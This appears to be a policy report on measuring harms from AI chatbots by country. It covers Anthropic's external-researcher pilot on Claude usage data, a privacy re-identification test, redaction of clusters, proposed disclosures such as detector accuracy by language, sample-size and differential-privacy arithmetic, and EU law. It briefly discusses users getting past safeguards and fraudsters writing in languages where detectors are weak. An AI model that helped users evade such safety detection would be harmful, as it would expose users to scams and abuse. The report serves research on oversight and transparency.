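The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise, the teams could publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed Anthropic. A company could most easily interpret the accuracy ground too broadly to resist an unwelcome finding. Anthropic says the corrections it requested concerned how the teams had described Insights. Anthropic also published the results it gave the teams, so other researchers can reanalyse the clusters.

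### What the Stanford team found

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* covers 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Among conversations with a task whose stakes Claude could assess, 56% involved consequential or high-stakes work, such as drafting a contract. That is about 37% of all conversations, because 34% had no such task. Anthropic's announcement, however, presents the 56% figure as over half of all Claude conversations.

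In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. About half contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, which often helped users clarify what they wanted.

The study does include results by country. The data have clusters for 153 countries, and the team compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations. Claude taught users at similar rates in all 19. In countries whose governments scored higher on an index of AI readiness, users more often asked for explanations (correlation 0.54) and less often took Claude's output as it was (−0.46). With only 19 countries, the second result is barely statistically significant.

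These comparisons concern learning, but the same method could also apply to questions about harms such as scams or self-harm. Anthropic supplied tables that cross each question with every other, including the user's country. The early results Anthropic has reported from Oxford and METR contain no country figures, and in early December 2026 its announcement still listed both write-ups as unfinished.

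The Stanford team's accuracy checks would be too weak for a study of harm. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until all ten matched. Even if the labels also matched on ten new conversations, Claude's true accuracy could still be only 74%. If a harm occurs in one conversation in a thousand, ten random conversations will almost certainly contain no cases.

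The team also checked that Claude's answers were spread across the available categories. This shows that a question separates conversations into groups, but it doesn't show whether they are in the right ones, because labels assigned at random would get the highest score.

### The attempt to identify users

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to try to identify users or learn private facts about them. Under Anthropic's threat model, an attacker knows how Insights works and can use anything on the public internet.

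The lab did not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

This is good evidence that the published clusters protect users, but weaker evidence that the data needed for harm monitoring would, since that data would cover narrower groups and repeat over time. Anthropic argues that attackers gain little by combining its studies because each uses a different random sample and period. It would reconsider that argument if it ran several studies on one sample or followed use over time.

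Higher minimums would also hide more harm in small countries. If a cluster needed at least 100 conversations, a harm found in one conversation in a thousand would be visible only in countries with about 100,000 sampled conversations or more.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules because it wanted the public to know about misuse. It redacted or removed clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the teams which ones and why.

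| Study | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares cover only the open-ended questions, where Claude writes the descriptions. The Oxford figures also exclude one question that Anthropic dropped because it suspected poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

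The Stanford team says Anthropic instead removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, before sharing the data. If so, those conversations are missing from every statistic in the study. Anthropic says that most misuse stayed in the data, and that a conversation in a redacted cluster could still count in the answers to other questions.

The sample size fits Anthropic's account better. Removing 4.28% of 250,000 conversations would have left about 239,000, but the Stanford team analysed 249,834. But Anthropic could have started with a larger sample.

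Deleting rule-breaking conversations before sharing the data could distort a study of misuse. If 5% of conversations broke the rules and Anthropic deleted four fifths of them, researchers would find misuse in about 1% of the remaining conversations. If the deleted share also varied by country, researchers could rank countries incorrectly. Even if Anthropic withheld only descriptions of evasion, outsiders could not use the results to study new jailbreaks.

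### Whether the pilot could work for monitoring harm

The pilot shows that outsiders can design studies of private conversations without reading them, and that results can be broken down by country. But it has serious gaps as a way to monitor harm. Each team received one sample from a short period, which cannot show whether a harm is growing. METR's sample spanned a model release, so it allows a before-and-after comparison but cannot show a long-term trend. The pilot also excluded API traffic, which leaves out companion apps that other companies build on Claude.

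The samples are also too small. In a country with 2,000 conversations, a harm found in one conversation in a thousand would appear about twice. Estimating such a rate to within half its value takes about 15,000 conversations per country, or 290,000 for 19 countries. Analyzing all of them would cost less than $150 at the 2024 cost of running Insights, although extra questions would cost more.

Staff time is the larger obstacle. Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, partly because people had to review each study's design and every cluster. Asking the same multiple-choice questions each month would require less review, since the questions would already be approved and Claude would write no new descriptions.

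Outsiders still depend on Anthropic for the evidence. Anka Reuel of the AI Observatory has complained that no independent source corroborates companies' usage reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that companies release summary statistics that outsiders cannot reanalyse. Anthropic agrees that real oversight needs external researchers who ask their own questions. It withholds the conversations to protect users, and says that repeated privacy reviews would have made the studies unworkable.

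Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversation text, but the pilot only partly resolves the critics' objections. Outsiders can now ask new questions and reanalyse the clusters, though Anthropic still draws the sample, its model labels the conversations, and its staff decide which results to release.

METR came closest to an independent check. It used Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. A study of harm would need a similar set of cases with known answers.

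Researchers can use donated conversations to roughly check company figures on common uses. OpenAI has reported that Indian users ask about coding at roughly three times the global median rate. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated data, India also had the highest share of programming conversations of the four countries, at 7.6%. But they labelled the conversations with an OpenAI model, so the two sources could share errors, and the sample is too small to check figures on rare harms.

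### Access at other companies

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. This is only Anthropic's impression of other companies, which may have private arrangements with researchers.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Economic Research Exchange, launched in June to support outside research on AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026). On the application form, OpenAI asks whether a project needs usage data from ChatGPT, the API, the programming tool Codex or another product, how detailed the data must be, and whether researchers need to link them to outside sources. If OpenAI approves such requests, researchers could study API traffic and connect it to other records, neither of which Anthropic's pilot allowed. But the programme covers economics, so a study of self-harm or fraud would probably not qualify.

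In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) points out that this does not meet a central request from researchers who study AI itself, who want model weights and training data. The offer also gives academics no records of how other people use ChatGPT.

Google and Microsoft have published studies of AI use, including Google's ATLAS report and Microsoft's country estimates, but the companies did the analysis themselves. Meta offers researchers a library of public social media posts. Nicholas proposed labeling the AI-generated posts, which would help researchers study deepfakes but not private conversations with Meta's chatbot. Outsiders can read 3,264 conversations with the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, published in sharetrawl. These are far too few to measure rare harms, and they do not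 show which country the users were in.

The EU's Digital Services Act could eventually give researchers more access. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users to share certain data with researchers. Nicholas noted in 2024 that a large chatbot might qualify as a search engine, but that regulators might treat its chats as private conversations, which the rule does not cover.

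## What would developers have to disclose for outsiders to correct the picture?

Anthropic's pilot let outsiders choose the questions but did not give them enough information to compare harm between countries. To do that, an analyst has to know how a developer locates users, which conversations it leaves out, and how often its detectors fail in each language. Developers could publish most of this without releasing any conversations.

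### Eight things to disclose

The table pairs each disclosure with the distortion it would help correct. "Proposed" means that a version of the item appears either among the data points that Stein and colleagues suggest governments request or among the indicators that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used to score AI companies. "Inferred" means that the item follows from the statistics, because an analyst could not make the correction without it.

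| Disclosure | Distortion it helps correct | Basis | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, conversations and messages by country, language and product | Heavier use that looks like greater danger | Proposed for country and product; inferred for language | Anthropic gives countries' shares of Claude use; OpenAI ranks countries |
| Case definitions, with the labelling instructions | Companies or years that count different things under one name | Inferred | OpenAI gives short definitions for its mental health figures |
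| Detector sensitivity and specificity in each language | Missed cases and false alarms that vary by language | Inferred | A few overall figures |
| Share of traffic excluded or not retained, by country | Coverage gaps | Inferred | Companies often name the excluded accounts but not their share of use |
| How the developer assigns location | VPN traffic, resellers and foreign billing addresses | Inferred | Anthropic and OpenAI use IP addresses |
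| Minimum group sizes, noise levels and rules for merging groups | Small countries that look free of harm | Inferred | OpenAI describes its noise; Anthropic gives some minimums |
| Dates of model, policy and classifier changes | Jumps in the count with no change in harm | Proposed for models; inferred for classifiers | All 13 companies in the index publish a change log for their models |
| Flags, bans, appeals and referrals to police, by country | Differences in enforcement that look like differences in behaviour | Proposed for enforcement totals; inferred for the rest | Anthropic publishes enforcement totals |

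Only the first and last items are counts of what users do, so privacy is a reason to limit disclosure of those two. It is a weak reason to withhold the other six, which describe the measurement.

Some disclosures are useful only if they are detailed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists a sensitivity of 98.7% for a monitor for biological risks. The monitor missed four cases, which implies a test set of about 300, so its true sensitivity on similar material could be from about 97% to 99.6%. But the cases came from testers who were trying to provoke dangerous answers, and the figure isn't broken down by language, so an analyst could not use it to correct a count of real conversations in Hindi.

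Developers would need to disclose dates because their detectors keep changing. Anthropic, for example, regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers in response to how people use its models.

### How the corrections would work together

Suppose a developer flags 0.12% of conversations in country A and 0.08% in country B, so the harm looks 50% more common in A. The developer then discloses that its detector has a sensitivity of 80% in A's language and 40% in B's, with a specificity of 99.96% in both. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives:

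**country A: (0.0012 − 0.0004) / 0.7996 = 0.10%**

**country B: (0.0008 − 0.0004) / 0.3996 = 0.10%**

The difference disappears. Next, the developer discloses that its data exclude 5% of conversations in A and 30% in B, where more business customers have asked it not to store their records. The harm rate in those conversations is unknown, but if it is between zero and three times the recorded rate, the overall rate is between 0.095% and 0.11% in A, and between 0.07% and 0.16% in B.

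Either country could now have the higher rate. An analyst who knew only the detector's accuracy would have concluded that the two were equally safe. Disclosing the excluded share shows the analyst that the data are still insufficient to rank the two countries and that a survey in country B would help most.

### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators in 2025. Five concern usage data: the channels the company collects it through, the amount of use, a dataset that sorts requests into categories, the policy on keeping and deleting data, and use by geography. Another five concern acceptable use policies, including whether the company publishes enforcement statistics and explains regional differences in its rules.

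| Company | Usage data (out of 5) | Acceptable use policy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 5 | 4 |
| IBM | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI, Midjourney | 1 | 3 |
| Google | 0 | 4 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |

Companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data, and Wan and colleagues found that none gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic scored highest among the companies with large consumer chatbots. OpenAI's only point was for its policy on keeping and deleting data, so it earned none for geographic statistics.

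The top two scores, Writer's and IBM's, are less impressive than they look because, for several indicators, the index gives a point to a company that explains why it does not have the data. Both companies sell mainly to businesses and disclosed that they lack information about how their customers use the models. Giving points for this is fair to the companies, but analysts still lack a denominator for calculating rates of harm.

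The scores are also a year old, and OpenAI has since published its country rankings, which might earn it a point for geography. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that they shared no information about usage trends. Disclosure about use has therefore improved, even though the index's average score for all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. That fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter.

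Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves.

A developer could satisfy all 100 indicators without disclosing its detectors' accuracy by language, how it locates users, or the size below which it withholds a figure. Adding these three items to a future edition would be an easy way to press companies to publish them.

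### Why small countries are hard to measure

Suppose a developer draws a random sample of 250,000 conversations, and a country accounts for 0.2% of use. The sample contains about 500 conversations from that country. If a harm occurs in 0.15% of them, the expected number of cases is:

**250,000 × 0.002 × 0.0015 = 0.75**

The sample has a 47% chance of containing no cases. One case would give an estimate of 0.2%, and two would give 0.4%. To expect 50 cases, the developer would need about 33,000 conversations from the country, or about 17 million sampled at random worldwide.

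Even then, the developer might have to withhold the figure to protect privacy. Anthropic says published data must not let anyone link a person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about a person or about a small group such as a local congregation, or expose an organisation's secrets. The minimum safe group size depends on the subject. For example, narrowing a cluster to 20 people who like swimming does less harm than narrowing it to 20 who want to end a relationship.

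#### Minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is a minimum group size. If the minimum were 50 cases, a country with 50 expected cases would fall below it almost half the time. To reach the minimum in 97% of samples, the developer would need to expect about 65 cases, which takes a random sample of about 22 million conversations.

A minimum count for publication can also bias the figures that do appear. Suppose a country averages 40 cases a month, and only months with at least 50 are published. By chance, the count reaches 50 in about 7% of months, and those months average 53. Anyone who uses only the published months will overestimate the harm by almost a third. Treating the withheld months as zero causes a much larger underestimate.

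Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a cluster contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not regard this as a privacy violation unless it exposes a person or small group. If a developer published a regional total and the figures for all but one country, readers could calculate the missing figure in the same way. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold a second country's figure too, which would remove still more data from the places with the least data.

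#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which OpenAI uses for its public statistics, relies on random noise instead of a cut-off. It guarantees that adding or removing one user changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. With one standard method for counts, called the Laplace mechanism, the noise has this standard deviation:

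**standard deviation = √2 × most that one user can add to all the counts combined / ε**

If the developer publishes a monthly count of one harm for a year and counts each user at most once a month, one user can add at most 12 to the year's total. With ε = 1, the noise in each monthly count then has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17. Publishing counts for 150 countries instead of one doesn't increase this noise, provided that each user is counted in only one country.

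The noise is the same size everywhere, so it distorts small countries' counts most. A true count of 50 could come out anywhere from 14 to 86, at the 95% level. If the developer published a single count for the whole year and counted each user once, the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 1.4. An annual figure is therefore far more useful than 12 monthly ones for rare harms in small countries.

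Adding noise has an advantage over setting a minimum group size because noise is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it. The average over many small countries therefore stays close to the truth, and an analyst who knows the noise level can allow for it. But if the developer changes negative results to zero, the average becomes too high.

#### When the conflict is real

Much of the difficulty in the example comes from the sample rather than the country. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a country with 0.2% of them has about 2 million. If 0.15% of those users show signs of suicidal planning, that is about 3,000 people a week. A developer that ran its detector on all its traffic could publish this number with little risk to anyone.

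Privacy becomes a serious obstacle when a country has 20,000 users and perhaps 30 cases, or when an analyst divides 3,000 cases by age, language and product. Five age groups, four languages and three products make 60 combinations, which would average 50 cases each, and many would have far fewer.

### Ways to measure small countries

The table shows what each remedy would take in the example, where one sample of 250,000 conversations contains 500 from the country.

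| Remedy | What it takes to expect 50 cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pool countries | 67 countries of the same size | Hides differences between them |
| Pool months | 67 monthly samples, or more than five years | Models and harms change in the meantime |
| Oversample the country | About 33,000 of its conversations | Does not help where total use is very low |
| Secure research environment | As many conversations as above, but researchers can study small groups inside it | Costly, and researchers may see private records |
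| Questions run by the developer | As many conversations as above | Outsiders depend on the developer's sample and labels |

Pooling data across countries works only if the countries are alike in ways that matter to the question being studied. Combining countries that share a language would be reasonable for studying a detector's errors, but it would be a poor way to find a scam that targets users of one country's banks. Pooling data across months suits a slow and stable harm. But over five years, a chatbot company will have replaced its models many times, so a five-year average would not describe any of them.

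Oversampling is the best first step. Drawing 33,000 conversations from each of 150 countries is about 5 million in total, less than a third of the 17 million a random sample would need to cover this one country. Labelling the 5 million would cost about $2,400 at the 2024 cost of running Anthropic Insights.

Oversampling weakens one protection against planted conversations. Anthropic considers it impractical for an attacker to plant conversations in a study, partly because they would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. In the example, oversampling makes each conversation from the small country 67 times as likely to be selected. Keeping the sampling dates secret until afterwards, as Anthropic does, would still make such an attack difficult.

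In a secure research environment, sometimes called a data clean room, approved researchers analyse individual records on a system they cannot copy from, and staff check every result before it leaves. They could fit one model to data from many small countries, or match flagged users with those who complained, as capture-recapture requires. Nicholas suggests that lawmakers let companies test such programmes without legal repercussions.

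Who runs the environment matters as much as how it works. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers control who gets access, which lets them favour research that suits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. They recommend that policymakers create a programme run by an independent intermediary. Funding raises a similar problem. Stein and colleagues point out that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives.

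If the developer runs outsiders' queries itself, it can give answers that reveal less than a count, such as whether the rate in Kenya is at least twice the rate in Ghana. Each answer still reveals something, so the developer would need to limit the number of queries or add noise to the answers.

For most harms, a developer could oversample small countries, publish annual counts with a stated amount of noise, and let researchers study the smallest groups in a secure environment.

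### Objections to disclosure

Companies have commercial reasons to keep usage data secret. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that regional usage figures could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic withheld its models' size, energy use and cost on competitive grounds. But Anthropic already publishes countries' shares of Claude use, so it apparently considers geography less sensitive. Nicholas also warns that rivals could use a model's replies to copy it cheaply, but none of the eight disclosures includes replies.

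A developer could also delay publication by several months, or give exact figures only to a regulator. A delay would do little harm to research on long-term trends. Confidential reporting is riskier. Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries it has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

Disclosure could also help abusers. If a company announced that its fraud detector caught 90% of cases in English and 40% in Tagalog, fraudsters would have a reason to write in Tagalog. This is the best argument for withholding part of the list, but it applies much less to self-harm or emotional dependence, where few users are trying to evade detection. Companies could therefore publish accuracy by language for those harms, and share the figures for deliberate abuse such as fraud only with vetted researchers. Published tests of open models already show abusers which languages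 are likely to be weak, so keeping all the figures secret protects users less than it seems to.

Another worry is that governments will use the data to watch their own citizens. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received two government requests for conversation content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data, covering 55. It provided data for nine of the 22 requests. OpenAI may disclose user data in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. US law allows OpenAI to report the number of national security requests it receives only in broad ranges.

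A table of harm rates would not identify anyone, but a store of conversations labelled for research could attract more requests for data. Developers can reduce this risk by deleting the labelled records once they have produced the totals, although nobody could then check the labels. They should also keep lawful but sensitive subjects out of the figures, since a count of users who criticise their government, for example, would be more useful to the police than to public health.

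A high figure could also stigmatise a country. Banks might treat customers from that country as fraudsters, and AI companies might restrict access there. The figure might even be wrong if foreign users had connected through local VPN servers. Publishing a range, the detector's accuracy and the method of assigning location would make such mistakes less likely. For scams, developers should state that the figure shows where the offenders appear to be, not where the victims live. Giving local health or consumer agencies the data before publication would let them check it and prepare a response. But if developers withheld the data altogether, a country could not ask them to fix a problem it did not know about.

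Companies may also fear looking worse than less careful competitors, but disclosing detection rates helps address this. If one company's detector catches 80% of cases and another's catches 20%, publishing both rates shows that the first company's higher count comes at least partly from better detection.

### What the law already allows

#### The Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Nicholas had suggested two years earlier that a large chatbot might qualify as a search engine under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations that come with this designation, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

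The designation brings ChatGPT under Article 40, which gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU and to assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, access to data already public on the service. This public data will be of little use for studying harm in private conversations.

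It is unclear whether the first route reaches those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold, but they are only part of ChatGPT's user base. The decision does not appear to separate search from chat. In an earlier case, the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, which suggests that ChatGPT's designation covers only search. However, OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat is arguably one.

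A request for data on how ChatGPT's search answers election questions would therefore have a good chance of success, while one for the number of suicidal users by country would depend on the broader reading. Several items on the disclosure list fit the wording of Article 40(4) well. Detector accuracy in French, Polish and Greek, for example, is direct evidence of whether a safeguard is adequate. OpenAI could still object that releasing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

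Researchers have used this route for other AI products. Harrington and Vermeulen describe how AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, joined AI Forensics in asking Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. AlgorithmWatch now has vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries are drawing readers away from news sites. Neither project measures harm to chatbot users. The law also covers only risks in the EU, so researchers could use it to compare Poland with France but not with Nigeria.

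Services below the threshold have lighter duties. Anthropic publishes reports on moderation, enforcement and complaints for the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* describes detection systems, user reports, action against accounts, and how its search provider blocks illegal web addresses. Anthropic's reports cover only those features, so an analyst cannot divide their totals by all Claude use in the EU to calculate a rate.

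#### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it. Signatories with the most capable models commit to monitoring them after release for systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. Suggested methods include user feedback, incident report forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

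This monitoring could produce much of the information on the disclosure list, but the results go mainly to the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public transparency from model developers, so the Code can only encourage them to consider publishing what they document. The Code also concentrates on large-scale risks, which leaves out many ordinary scams and harmful replies. Outsiders would benefit most if the AI Office published aggregate figures in a common format.

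#### Collection by governments

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect usage data themselves. They suggest requesting information such as the number of users, the volume of use in each region and sector, and what people use an application for. Volume by region would supply the denominator that OpenAI's rankings lack.

Governments could begin by asking AI companies for aggregate data, much as payment companies already provide it to the UK's Office for National Statistics. But the companies that volunteer may differ from those that refuse, which would add another selection effect. A law requiring disclosure could avoid this. Stein and colleagues see a useful model in the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the statistics office require businesses to submit data.

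Such laws are easiest to enforce against companies with a presence in the country, so a small state may have little power over a foreign developer. Governments that collected the data separately could also define a user or a region differently, and their figures would then be no easier to compare than the companies' own. An agreed template, covering at least the first five rows of the disclosure list, would let statistics offices in Nairobi and London ask the same developer for the same figures.
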